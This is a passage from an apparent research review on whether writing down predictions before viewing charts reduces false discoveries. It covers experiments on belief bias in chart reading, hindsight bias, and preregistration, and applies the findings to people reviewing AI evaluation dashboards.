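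In 2023, Koonchanok and colleagues ran the experiment that did score the findings. They first needed questions on which ordinary people have some prior knowledge, and a true answer for each. They wrote 40 questions about pairs of quantities, asked 40 crowdworkers what relationship they expected, and kept 16 of the questions. On average, the crowdworkers expected little or no relationship in eight of these (such as a programmer's income and free time), a positive one in four (such as a singer's social media followers and record sales), and a negative one in four (such as phone use and sleep).

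The researchers then set the true slopes to agree with the crowd, using 0 for the first eight questions and 0.5 or −0.5 for the others, on a scale from −1 to 1. They generated every scatterplot from these invented relationships rather than from real data about programmers or singers.

To produce misleading charts, they drew many random samples from each relationship and measured the slope of each sample. They called a sample spurious if its slope differed from the true slope by at least 0.175. About 37% of 9-point samples were spurious, compared with 5% to 7% of 40-point samples. The slopes of the spurious 9-point samples were off by 0.27 on average, enough to make two unrelated quantities look connected.

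In the first experiment, 80 American crowdworkers each judged all 16 questions. Fourteen questions showed samples of 9 points, and six of these samples were spurious. The other two showed samples of 40 points, and neither was spurious. The instructions warned that samples could be noisy, especially with few points.

Suppose the question is about programmers' income and free time. A participant in the prediction group first records a prediction by setting the trend line and uncertainty slider. Grey dots around the line, replaced five times a second, show the kind of data the prediction implies. On the next screen, the participant sees the sample beside the prediction and judges whether the sample is reliable. The participant then sets the line again, describes the true relationship in words and explains how the sample affected the prediction.

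The 40 people in the control group skipped only the first step, the prediction. They saw the sample, said whether it was reliable, and then set a line and described the relationship like everyone else. So both groups used the trend line and had a chance to reflect before answering.

One researcher coded each written answer as describing a positive relationship, a negative one or none, without knowing which group it came from. Answers that described a "slight" or "very weak" relationship counted as none. A second coder checked about 5% of the answers and mostly agreed. An answer was correct if it matched the true relationship, even if the sample suggested otherwise.

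The prediction group was right 54% of the time and the control group 44.5%. The false discovery rate was 47.2% with prediction and 53.5% without.

The paper's headline figures of 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries are relative changes. The rate of correct inferences rose 9.5 percentage points from 44.5%, and the false discovery rate fell 6.3 points from 53.5%. At those rates, a report claiming 20 patterns would contain about 9.4 false ones on average instead of 10.7.

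In the experiment, people who predicted first did not appear to miss more real relationships. Their advantage in accuracy was about the same whether or not a relationship existed, and their final trend lines were closer to the true slopes. Both groups took about 53 minutes to finish, so predicting added hardly any time overall.

### How strong the result is

The evidence for better accuracy is fairly good. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between questions, the odds of a correct answer were about twice as high in the prediction group (95% interval 1.38 to 2.93 times).

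The evidence is weaker for false discoveries, the result a reviewer cares about most. The paper reports no significance test for the difference in false discovery rates. Each group gave about 626 usable answers. If around 450 of them claimed a relationship, and all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the 6.3-point reduction would run from about zero to 13 points. Up to 16 answers came from the same person, so the real interval is probably wider. A real reduction is plausible because accuracy improved, but 12% is not a precise estimate.

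Both groups also did badly in absolute terms. Half of the questions had no true relationship, so a participant who always answered "no relationship" would have been right 50% of the time and made no false discoveries. A participant who always claimed a relationship, and got the direction right whenever one existed, would have had a false discovery rate of 50%. The control group's rate was slightly above 50%, and the prediction group's was slightly below.

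The experiments contained different numbers of real patterns, so their false discovery rates are hard to compare directly. The table lists each rate next to the rate people would have had by reporting everything.

| Experiment and group | Share of candidate patterns that were real | False share if people reported everything | False share of what they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zgraggen and colleagues, free exploration | About 10% of pairs | About 90% | 74% |
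| Sarma and colleagues, dots only | 30% | 70% | Above 45% |
| Sarma and colleagues, intervals | 30% | 70% | 39% |
| Sarma and colleagues, curves | 30% | 70% | 34% |
| Koonchanok and colleagues, first experiment, no prediction | 50% | 50% | 53.5% |
| Koonchanok and colleagues, first experiment, prediction | 50% | 50% | 47.2% |

Zgraggen's participants also made claims about averages and other features, so the first row is only a rough comparison. Even so, the people in the scatterplot experiment were unusually ready to see relationships. Koonchanok and colleagues suggest that they wanted to discover something and were reluctant to report no relationship. Professional reviewers might make fewer false discoveries to begin with, and so benefit less from predicting first, or they might be just as eager to find something.

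The prediction group's advantage was about the same for spurious samples as for the others. The researchers had expected a larger advantage for spurious samples, which is the pattern that should appear if making a prediction works by protecting people from misleading data.

Part of the reason may be how they defined a spurious sample. When the true slope was 0.5, a sample with a slope of 0.77 counted as spurious because it was too steep, although it supported the right answer. Each participant saw just three spurious samples from unrelated quantities, the only kind that resembled the geometry reviewer's problem, where a pattern appears purely by chance.

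People who had predicted first were also less willing to trust the large samples. Their odds of calling one reliable were 0.31 times those of the control group. None of the large samples was spurious, so this distrust was a mistake. One participant saw a large sample that did not match their prediction and concluded that the sample must be wrong. Koonchanok and colleagues suspect that participants anchored on their predictions.

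The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.82, because each person saw only two large samples. One of these was always the first chart, which participants saw before they had any small samples to compare it with. But a reviewer who dismissed a solid result on 2,000 questions because it contradicted a forecast would make the same error.

### The second experiment

Koonchanok and colleagues then tried to correct this tendency. They showed 120 new participants equal numbers of small and large samples. Everyone predicted first. One group of 40 saw no added graphics. For a second group, the tool coloured points red if they were far from the participant's predicted line, to make contrary evidence harder to ignore. A third group saw a shaded band showing where 95% of new points should fall, as estimated from the sample.

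Neither addition made a reliable difference. The three groups' false discovery rates ranged from 44.6% to 46.7%, and their accuracy and trust in the samples were also similar. The red points may have prevented slightly more false discoveries than the shaded band when no relationship existed, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

These rates are close to the 47.2% in the first experiment's prediction group, and the paper presents that as further support. The second experiment shows that people who predict first get similar results in another sample of crowdworkers, but it had no group that skipped the prediction, so it could not show again that predicting helps.

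The shaded band's failure doesn't necessarily contradict Sarma and colleagues' finding that uncertainty displays helped, because the two displays showed different things. Sarma's intervals and curves showed the uncertainty of the average, the quantity participants had to judge. The band in the scatterplots showed the spread of individual points, which stays wide even with a lot of data. Going from 9 points to 40 narrows such a band by only about a fifth at its centre, while an interval for the average shrinks by more than half. A reviewer deciding whether a score has really changed needs an interval for the score.

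Most of the false discoveries in the second experiment must have come from scatterplots that were nearly flat. Each participant saw eight questions with no true relationship, and only one of the eight came with a spurious sample, yet about 45% of the relationships people reported were false. People were reading relationships into charts that barely showed any, or were reporting what they already believed.

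This makes the results harder to apply to a dashboard. The geometry reviewer sees a real 20-point jump on the screen and takes it too seriously, whereas much of the possible improvement in the scatterplot experiments was in accepting that a shapeless cloud of points had no pattern.

Measuring the slopes might have helped more than making predictions. In the first experiment, 10 of the 16 samples were not spurious. Someone who measured each slope and called anything flatter than 0.25 "no relationship" would have got all ten right, for an accuracy of at least 62.5%. The participants could not have known to use 0.25, because they did not know that the true slopes were always 0, 0.5 or −0.5. But the comparison suggests that many errors came from misjudging the chart itself, and software can measure a slope or a difference in scores without anyone making a prediction.

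### Why predicting may have helped

Koonchanok and colleagues offer two explanations and think both may apply. Predicting may make people more sceptical, since someone who has just recalled what they know about programmers and free time may be slower to believe an odd-looking scatterplot. It may also make them think harder about the data, much as students often learn more when they explain material to themselves.

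The results offer little support for scepticism as an explanation. The prediction group was not significantly less trusting overall (p = 0.08), and its distrust was clearest for the large samples, where it was misplaced. Scepticism should also have helped most with spurious samples, but it did not.

Predicting helped evenly across all kinds of sample, which fits deeper processing better, but the researchers did not measure how hard people were thinking. Total time stayed the same despite the extra step, which suggests that predicting did not make people study the charts for longer. In PredictMe, people who drew predictions spent less time looking at the data but gave reasons for their conclusions about twice as often, which is some evidence that they thought more.

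The gain in accuracy may instead have come from participants relying on intuition. Because the researchers had set the true relationships to match the crowd's beliefs, a participant who ignored the scatterplot and reported a typical person's intuition would often have been right. Asking for a prediction brings that intuition to mind and keeps it on the screen beside the data. This would improve accuracy on both spurious and ordinary samples, which is what happened. It would also make people distrust large samples that didn't match their own prediction.

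The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They note that people in both groups could fall back on their intuition, although only one group had just been asked to state it. They suggest repeating the experiment with true relationships that contradict what most people believe. Until someone does, we can't tell whether predicting first improved chart reading in general or pushed people towards beliefs that happened to be correct. People reviewing AI evaluations need the general improvement more, because the most important results may be ones that few people expected.

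The animation of flickering dots may also have helped. Before judging a sample, people in the prediction group watched many random sets of points drawn from a single relationship, so they could see how much such sets vary. This is similar to the simulated charts that Hullman and Gelman recommend. The control group saw the animation only when they set their line after the sample. A reviewer who types "50%, give or take 10" into a form doesn't see the animation, and sees the forecast beside the result only if the dashboard is built to show it. The experiment combined the prediction, the animation and the displayed forecast, so nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain with a typed forecast alone.

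The participants also couldn't choose what to look at. They had to judge each of 16 charts, one at a time. A reviewer chooses which of many subgroups to open and which to write about, and PredictMe suggests that predicting changes those choices. An experiment on dashboards would have to measure how predicting affects both these choices and the reviewer's judgment of each chart, because a reviewer might judge each chart better and still overlook the one that mattered.

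A limited search of preprints from 2024 to 2026 found no repeat of the 2023 comparison. Koonchanok and colleagues later moved on to comparing people's judgments with Bayesian models. The direct evidence that predicting first reduces false discoveries in chart reading therefore comes from one experiment with 80 crowdworkers.

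## Experiments in which prior beliefs help or mislead chart readers

In the 2023 scatterplot experiment, people who predicted first may have done better only because their intuitions happened to be right. Other experiments clearly show that prior beliefs change what people take from a chart, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. It is much less clear whether writing those beliefs down first makes their influence more helpful or harmful, because in most of these experiments either everyone stated a belief or nobody did.

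### Human priors against statistical models

In *Trust Your Gut*, Koonchanok and colleagues tested whether people could judge noisy charts better than a statistical model could. They used 24 questions about how everyday quantities are related, such as time on social media and hours of sleep. As in the 2023 experiment, the true answers came from crowdworkers' expectations, this time the average of 61 people's replies.

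For each question, the 222 participants recorded the relationship they expected and their confidence in it. They then saw a random sample of 7, 15 or 30 observations beside their prediction and gave a final answer. A third of the participants saw scatterplots, a third bar charts, and a third icon arrays, which show each observation as a coloured symbol.

The researchers gave the same samples to two Bayesian models, which combine a prior with data by the rules of probability. One model used the prior the participant had just recorded. The other used a flat prior, which treats every possible relationship as equally likely beforehand, so its results depended only on the data.

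The flat-prior model was the most accurate overall, and the participants were the least accurate. If the participants' priors had been good, the model that used them should have been the most accurate. The average answer from each of the three was within 0.03 of the true slope, on a scale from −1 to 1, and they differed more in how much their individual answers varied. Typical errors, roughly calculated from the reported figures, were 0.18 for the flat-prior model, 0.22 for the model with human priors and 0.29 for the participants.

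A forecast makes an estimate worse only if its error is larger than its stated uncertainty allows for, so the participants must have been too sure of their priors. The priors did harm only because individuals strayed from the crowd's average belief, which was correct by design. Outside the laboratory, that average can be wrong too. Averaging forecasts from several reviewers would cancel some of their individual errors but none of the errors they share.

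The participants were also overconfident in their final answers, with stated uncertainty off by 33 points on a 100-point scale. The model that used their priors was overconfident by 25 points, and the flat-prior model was underconfident by 9. A reviewer who writes "50%, give or take five" is probably giving too narrow a range.

People did better than the models when the sample was misleading. A sample correlation that was 0.4 too high raised the flat-prior model's answer by about 0.25, the other model's by 0.15 and the average person's by 0.11 (14% of the samples were off by at least 0.4 in either direction). People seem to have noticed that some charts looked wrong and discounted them more than the rules of probability justify. They also correctly discounted small samples more than large ones, unlike people in the 2023 experiment, who distrusted large samples. A sample with 30 points moved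 their answers about twice as far as an equally misleading one with 7.

This resistance is less useful to a single reviewer than it may seem, because individual answers varied by about 0.28 around the average. Even on a misleading sample, one person's answer could easily be further from the truth than the flat-prior model's. The reviewer also can't tell which samples are misleading, and on samples that matched the truth, the flat-prior model's answers were almost four times as close to the truth as people's.

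The participants also judged every chart they were given, so the experiment doesn't show how well their instincts would work on results picked out for being striking, like the tallest bar on a dashboard.

### Questions on which people agree

Koonchanok and colleagues also sorted the questions by how much the 61 crowdworkers had agreed. Most workers expected no relationship between the lengths of people's first and last names, so that question was high-consensus. The question about alcohol and stress was low-consensus because the workers disagreed more.

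Misleading samples swayed people less on high-consensus questions. A sample whose correlation was 0.4 too high raised their answers by about 0.08 on those questions and 0.14 on low-consensus questions. On average, their answers were almost exactly right on high-consensus questions and slightly too low on low-consensus ones. Consensus made almost no difference to the flat-prior model, which did not use people's beliefs.

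The design makes this result hard to avoid. Because the researchers set the truth to the crowdworkers' average, nearly every individual prior is close to the truth when the crowdworkers agree, and many must be far from it when they disagree. The experiment therefore shows that accurate priors protect people from noise, but it can't show that agreement is a sign of accuracy, because the crowd could not agree on something false.

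AI reviewers might well share a false belief. Suppose they all expect a new training method to bring the usual small gains, but it has brought a large one. The same reliance on prior beliefs that protected people from misleading samples would then lead the reviewers to dismiss a correct chart.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed 148 people only scatterplots and made the true relationships either half or twice as uncertain. The gap between people and the models stayed about the same, although the researchers had expected it to narrow when the data were less informative because intuition would count for more. High consensus and low uncertainty each helped people ignore misleading samples, but consensus didn't help more when uncertainty was high.

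The largest samples in both experiments had only 30 points, and the researchers expect statistical models to have a greater advantage with more data. They also note that their participants were probably not experts and could not choose which charts to look at.

### Beliefs that distort the reading itself

A reader can misjudge what a chart shows even before deciding how far to trust the data. Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022) measured this directly in *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?*. They taught crowdworkers to estimate correlations from scatterplots, then showed them four plots with the axes labelled only "X" and "Y". After an unrelated task, the crowdworkers saw the same plots again with real labels. Two pairs of labels were plausible (gun ownership and violent crime, environmental regulations and air quality) and two were absurd (lawyers and rainfall, trees and people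 whose names start with T).

With the neutral labels, people's average estimates were close to the true correlations of 0.4 and 0.6. With real labels, their estimates moved towards their beliefs. According to the paper's summary, people who believed in a relationship overestimated the correlation by about 0.1, and people who didn't believe in it underestimated the correlation by about the same amount. The statistical model implies a slightly smaller effect, about 0.02 for each step on a seven-point scale of belief. A control group that saw meaningless letters both times did not show the same shift, so the labels were responsible.

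With 20 points and a true correlation of 0.5, sampling error is about 0.17, which is larger than the distortion of 0.1. With 1,000 points, sampling error falls to about 0.02. The distortion would then matter more if it stayed the same size, but the researchers didn't test whether it does.

The researchers can't tell whether people saw the dots differently or saw them correctly but chose an answer that suited their beliefs. Either way, they suggest forming an impression of the data before reading the labels. On a dashboard, a reviewer could hide the category names until they have noted which bars stand out. This is almost the opposite of predicting first, since the reviewer can't have expectations about a category without knowing its name. A reviewer could do both by writing the forecasts, reading the unlabelled chart, and then revealing the names.

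Viewing a chart more than once may also reduce bias from prior beliefs. Malitek, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Encoding Opportunities Mitigate Belief-Based Bias in Correlation Estimation*, a conference poster, showed 64 people eight scatterplots on topics such as commuting and stress, for five seconds at a time. Four of the plots appeared once and four appeared three times. Bias fell with repeated viewing, especially among people whose beliefs were fairly weak. In a second experiment, with 72 people, they kept total viewing time constant and found that bias depended on the number of viewings. In earlier work, the same group could predict people's bias from where they looked, but only during the first second and a half. If the benefit of repeated viewing holds for dashboards, returning to a chart several times would be better than studying it once for longer.

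Beliefs also affect which pattern people notice. *Contextualization or Rationalization?* (Wang, Borland and colleagues, 2026) used scatterplots that could be read as a trend or as separate clusters. Ten pilot viewers had split evenly on each plot, and the researchers then put different labels on the same plots. Some labels paired variables with an obvious causal link, such as engine horsepower and car price, and others paired variables without one, such as savings and credit risk.

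The dots were the same under both sets of labels. When the labels included an obvious causal link, the 60 online participants gave a trend as their main observation 89% of the time. When there was no such link, they did so 31% of the time and more often mentioned clusters, outliers or the range of the data. Explicitly causal wording, such as "leads to", appeared in 34% of the first set of responses and under 3% of the second.

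Ten more people, all familiar with statistical charts, explained their reasoning aloud. When a pattern fitted their beliefs, they tended to accept it and add supporting detail, such as suggesting that the most expensive points might be race cars. When a clear pattern conflicted with their beliefs, they looked for reasons to discount it. One participant who saw an unexpected link between gender and cholesterol wondered whether the data came from patients with a related disease. Another wrote "Don't trust it" beside a chart linking coffee to better grades. All ten showed both behaviours, which the researchers call contextualization and rationalization.

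Discounting an odd result can be reasonable. The charts in this study did not describe real relationships, so the participant who distrusted the coffee data was right. An AI reviewer who sees an unexpected jump in geometry scores and suspects that the test questions leaked into the training data may well be right too. Looking for leaks only when a score is surprising is risky, because an expected score can be just as contaminated. A reviewer who is busy adding details to support an expected score is unlikely to check it.

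### Captions that agree or disagree with the reader

Many charting tools now write short summaries of the data, and these can strengthen or weaken a reader's bias. Li, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias*, showed 1,080 people grids of bar charts about COVID-19 vaccination or plant-based diets. The charts were deliberately ambiguous, and pilot viewers split about evenly over whether the bars went up or down. Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement, for example that vaccination should be mandatory, and then how strongly the chart supported it.

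The researchers scored bias from −100 to 100, with positive scores for people who thought the ambiguous chart supported their own view. Bias averaged 18.6 with no caption, 26.0 with a caption describing a pattern that agreed with the reader's belief, and 12.0 with a caption describing one that disagreed. People with stronger beliefs were more biased whatever the caption. Captions about an overall correlation had a clear effect on bias, but captions that only gave an average did not differ reliably from having no caption.

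The researchers suggest that software could ask for a reader's belief and then display evidence against it. An evaluation dashboard could do this with a recorded forecast. If the reviewer predicted no change in geometry, it could display the strongest sign of a change, and if the reviewer predicted a gain, it could display a note that the test had only 20 questions. Highlighting contrary points in red did not reliably help in the 2023 study, so a written sentence may work better than a colour. But Li's team measured whether people took an ambiguous chart as support for their view, not whether they reached true conclusions. A caption that draws attention to contrary noise could itself produce a false discovery.

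### Whether recording the belief makes a difference

*Mitigating Confirmation Bias through Hand-Drawing Videos* (2026) lists drawing one's expectations before seeing the data as one way to reduce confirmation bias, because readers can then compare their expectations directly with the data. The experiments on bias offer little evidence about whether this works.

The most relevant comparison comes from Xiong and colleagues, who ran two versions of their study. In one, 295 people rated their beliefs after seeing all the charts. In the other, 300 people rated them at the start. The bias was almost the same size in both, so stating a belief first made little difference. However, the researchers recruited the two samples separately, and people only rated their agreement with a sentence. Unlike participants in the 2023 experiment, they did not predict a correlation or see their answer beside the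 chart.

The same comparison gives a good reason to record beliefs early. People who rated the absurd relationships before seeing the charts gave them about 1.5 out of 7 on average, while those who rated them afterwards gave about 2.2. Seeing a single scatterplot of lawyers and rainfall seems to have made people more willing to say they believed in a connection, and anyone who asked them only afterwards would have mistaken the higher rating for a prior belief. Ratings for the two plausible relationships did not differ reliably between the groups. Reviewers are therefore likely to remember their expectations least accurately where they had no firm view to begin with, as with an obscure subgroup.

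Li and colleagues asked everyone to state their belief just before reading the chart, and the readers were still biased, so recording a belief is evidently not enough to remove its influence. But no group skipped the question, so the experiment can't show whether recording beliefs made the bias larger or smaller. *Trust Your Gut* has the same limitation, because all its participants recorded a prior.

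One study included a randomized comparison, though it measured different outcomes. In *The Impact of Elicitation and Contrasting Narratives*, Rogha, Sah and colleagues gave 288 people three short news articles with charts about US drug overdoses. Before seeing the real trend, one group drew the trend they expected, and a second chose a description of it, such as "slight increase", from a menu. A third group only read the articles.

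Drawing raised the odds of a higher surprise rating for the articles to about 1.5 times those of people who only read, with an interval from just above 1 to about 2.2. Choosing from a menu had no clear effect on surprise. Neither method made people more interested in the articles or more likely to recommend them.

Many people became more concerned about overdoses after reading, but those who had predicted first changed their views no more than the others did, despite their surprise. When participants later redrew the trends from memory, neither prediction group was clearly more accurate than the group that had only read, although people who had drawn their predictions did slightly better than those who had used the menu. Recall and attitudes followed the same pattern in a second study of 307 people, which added charts on other causes of death for contrast. Rogha and colleagues also describe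 an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which predicting and then explaining the data improved recall and comprehension for people who knew little about the topic.

The articles reported real trends, so nobody in this study could be fooled by noise, but the result still suggests that forecasts need to be detailed. A reviewer who predicts "slight improvement" may not be surprised by any of the many scores that fit that description. A predicted score with a range is easier to contradict. Xiao and colleagues cite research in which people described uncertain quantities more accurately by drawing a distribution than by stating a few cut-off points, so a simple drawing tool might work even better.

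People who record a belief could also drift back to it after accepting new evidence. Gupta, Karduni and Wall (2023) tested for this drift in *Belief Decay or Persistence?*. Their 101 participants drew the relationship they expected between two variables, such as education and income. Each then saw 50 data points generated to contradict their prediction. They drew their new belief, played Tetris for five minutes and drew their belief again.

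The researchers expected the second drawing to move back towards the original prediction, but it did not do so systematically (p = 0.73). People with firmer priors did not drift further either. Some people went back, and a few explained that they had forgotten the data and returned to their first belief. Others held steady or moved further towards the data.

Many participants had updated their beliefs without being convinced. When asked afterwards whether the data had been manipulated, participants answered "likely" or "very likely" in about half of cases and "unlikely" or "not likely at all" in only 15%. Five minutes is also much shorter than the days or weeks between reading a dashboard and finishing a capability report. The result is mildly reassuring about reviewers who accept a surprising score, but because everyone in the study had recorded a prior, it doesn't show what effect recording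 one had.

The table shows which of these studies could test the effect of recording a belief. Only one randomly assigned people to state a belief or not, and it did not check whether their conclusions about noisy data were true.

| Study | When people stated their beliefs | Comparison with people who had not stated a belief first | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koonchanok and colleagues | Before every chart | None | Accuracy about a known relationship |
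| Xiong and colleagues | Before the charts or after them | Separate sample | Accuracy of estimated correlations |
| Wang and colleagues | Never (taken from an earlier survey) | None | Which patterns people described |
| Li and colleagues | Before every chart | None | Support seen in an ambiguous chart |
| Rogha and colleagues | Before every chart, in two of three groups | Randomized | Surprise, recall and attitudes |
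| Gupta and colleagues | Before the data, just after and five minutes later | None | Change in belief over time |

These studies don't contradict the 2023 finding that predicting first reduced false discoveries, but they suggest that the benefit depends on how good the predictions are. None of these experiments varied both whether people made predictions and whether the common belief was right.

### Trends and logarithmic axes

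Nearly all of this research used everyday topics, and most of it used scatterplots. People who review AI evaluations also read scaling plots, which show how a model's performance changes as developers use more computing power, data or time. The reviewer usually wants to know where the line will go next, or whether the latest model is above the trend. That takes a different skill from judging whether the points in a scatterplot have a slope.

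Scaling plots often use logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which is easier to extend by eye. People who see the raw numbers instead have to work out the multiplication themselves. If a quantity goes 100, 200, 400, someone who adds 200 each time will predict 600 and 800, while continued doubling gives 800 and 1,600.

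Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate such growth exponential-growth bias. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (2020) showed participants a country's weekly COVID-19 cases and asked them to predict the numbers for weeks 4 and 5. Participants earned a bonus if they came within 5%. But they read the cases from a table, so the task did not involve a chart or a choice of axis.

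On a logarithmic axis, small errors in drawing a line become large errors in the forecast. Suppose the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every six months, so that it grows 64-fold in three years. A reviewer who draws the line slightly too flat, implying a doubling every seven months, will predict growth of about 35-fold. On a chart with three centimetres for each factor of ten, the two lines end less than a centimetre apart. If prior beliefs can shift an estimated correlation by 0.1, they could plausibly tilt a hand-drawn line by that much, though the experiments on belief did not test this.

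Researchers have studied lines fitted by eye for decades. Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2022), in *Eye Fitting Straight Lines in the Modern Era*, compared lines people drew through points with the results of statistical regression. Their method came from "You Draw It", a *New York Times* feature in which readers draw what they expect before seeing the real data. Correll and Heer (2017), in *Regression by Eye*, studied curved and wave-like trends as well as straight ones. Curved trends matter for benchmarks because a score capped at 100% cannot keep rising steadily.

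Graphics Group @ ISU's *You draw it with r2d3* (2021) describes an experiment that used lineups of charts to test whether the choice of scale affects how well people notice differences between exponential trends. The equivalent task for a reviewer would be judging whether a new model's results really depart from the trend of earlier ones.

*Beware of Validation by Eye* (2024) compared how people check a line through a scatterplot with how they fit one themselves. In one task, participants said whether a line was too steep, too flat or about right. In the other, they set the slope with a slider. Most scaling plots reach the reviewer with a line already drawn, so the reviewer's task is more like the first. A reviewer who is good at setting the slope could still be too willing to accept a company's fitted line.

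*The Effect of Smoothing on the Interpretation of Time Series Data* (2023), which used COVID-19 charts, had people draw their own extrapolations because a choice of ready-made lines could influence their answers. Drawing has practical problems, since people's devices differ and some participants moved the mouse backwards, which produced false jumps in their lines. A reviewer forecasting from a scaling plot could avoid both the influence of a ready-made line and the problems with drawing by writing down a number and a range for the next model before seeing the company's fitted line.

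## Evidence from preregistration and recorded forecasts in other sciences

Once people know a result, they tend to think they could have predicted it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias and have studied it for fifty years. It is one of the main reasons to write forecasts down. Researchers in several fields have also long used preregistration, and medicine has thousands of published subgroup results that resemble the breakdowns on an AI dashboard.

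### Results that seem obvious afterwards

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) found that people misremember their own predictions as closer to what happened than they were. Some change of mind after an event is reasonable. For example, suppose someone draws four balls from an urn containing an unknown mix of red and blue, and gets two of each. The chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%, but if that ball is blue, it makes sense to raise the estimate a little. Fischhoff and Beyth suspected that in real life people often just stop being surprised, without having learned anything, which nobody can check without a record of what those people predicted.

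Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) tested whether the same thing happens with scientific results. Participants read descriptions of experiments. Some learned how each experiment had turned out and judged how likely a repeat was to give the same result. Others did not know the outcome and judged how likely that result would be to repeat if it occurred. Although both groups were reasoning from the same evidence, those who believed the result had happened found it less surprising and were more confident that it would repeat. A reviewer with this bias would be less likely to ask for a second set of geometry questions.

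The bias shrank, but did not disappear, when participants had to explain how the experiment could have come out the other way. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, Fischhoff similarly advised asking whether one would have believed the opposite result, though he had no evidence at the time that this worked. The geometry reviewer could try to explain an imaginary fall to 30%. If "the extra training on code crowded out geometry" comes to mind as easily as "the extra training on code improved its reasoning", neither explanation is much evidence.

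Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully replicated the first experiment of the 1977 study with 608 people, according to *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, a page in FORRT's online catalogue of replications. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, which would put a typical person who knew the result above about two thirds of those who did not. Fischhoff's original 1975 study, which used historical events, has a worse record. FORRT lists two failed replications, one from 2025, and one success.

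Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, found little hindsight bias among 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, but everyone in these experiments had to explain an alternative outcome before giving their ratings, and the researchers suspect that this removed the bias. They also describe an experiment by Sanna and colleagues in which people who gave two thoughts about an alternative outcome of a war judged it more likely, while people who had to give ten judged it less likely, apparently because the later ones were hard to think of. It is probably enough to ask a reviewer of AI evaluation charts for one or two reasons why the result could have been different.

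A reviewer can explain how the opposite result could have occurred even after seeing the dashboard, because this requires no forecast. But the exercise leaves no record of how often the reviewer is wrong. According to the abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), people who see no surprises in the past may often be surprised in the future. Someone who believes they foresaw every past jump in AI scores will probably give too narrow a range for the next one.

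### When researchers had to commit in advance

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had declared their main outcome in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, before publishing.

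The later trials' positive results were mostly on outcomes other than the main one. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the trials might have reported success, not far below the earlier rate. Some of these benefits may have been real, but because the trials measured several outcomes, chance could explain many of them.

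Other things changed around 2000 besides registration. The institute became directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, and ordinary heart care kept improving, which left less for a new treatment to add. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of registration from that of the date, and Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim. They do rule out the explanation that later trials more often compared new drugs with effective older drugs instead of placebos, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods.

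The choice of outcome also changed. Going by the paper's list of trials, about half of the earlier ones measured intermediate signs such as blood pressure or narrowed arteries, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Those signs are usually easier to improve than survival. But the decline is just as steep among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events. About 7 of 14 such trials found a benefit before 2000, compared with 1 of 21 afterwards.

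For a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers from the same period that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

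They think a plausible reason is that registered reports are less affected by publication bias (journals and authors leaving negative results unpublished), inflated false-alarm rates, or both. Researchers may also choose this format for hypotheses they doubt, so the comparison can't show how many of the ordinary papers would have failed under the stricter rules.

It also doesn't show what share of the positive results were false, because publication bias and inflated false-alarm rates affect that share differently. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, half of them true, with tests that detect 80% of true effects and give false alarms for 5% of the false hypotheses. On average, they get 40 true positives and 2.5 false ones, so about 43% of their results are positive and 6% of the positives are false. If journals publish every positive result but fewer than two of the negative ones, 96%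 of published results will be positive, but still 6% of the positives will be false. If researchers instead try different analyses until one works, and this raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 40%, a third of the positives will be false.

A reviewer of AI evaluation charts can make both mistakes. Leaving the flat bars out of a report hides how many comparisons the reviewer made, so readers can't tell how impressive the reported differences are. Deciding what counts as a pattern only after seeing the chart adds false discoveries.

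Economists have looked for signs of the second mistake, p-hacking, in which researchers adjust their analyses until a result becomes significant. This leaves suspiciously many results just past the significance threshold. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials published in 15 leading economics journals. Preregistered studies had test statistics much like those of the others, and only preregistered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

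Their explanation is that many registrations include no analysis plan, or one too vague to limit researchers' choices once they have the data. An AI reviewer who writes "expect maths to improve" likewise leaves open which maths subgroups count and how to score them. Of the three comparisons, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of the plan, since both groups of economists had registered their studies. But nobody assigned the plans at random, and economists who write complete ones may be more careful in other ways.

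### Subgroup claims in clinical trials

Medical researchers often report whether a treatment worked better for some patients, such as women or people with advanced disease, than for others. These comparisons closely resemble AI benchmark breakdowns because both split a study designed to answer one overall question into many small groups, and readers look for the group that stands out.

*Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims* (Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues, 2017) checked 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of randomized trials. Only 46 (39%) had statistical support in the trial's own data. Most of these failed other standards, such as naming the subgroup in advance or adjusting for the number of tests. Other researchers had tried to confirm only 5 of the 46, and none of the attempts succeeded.

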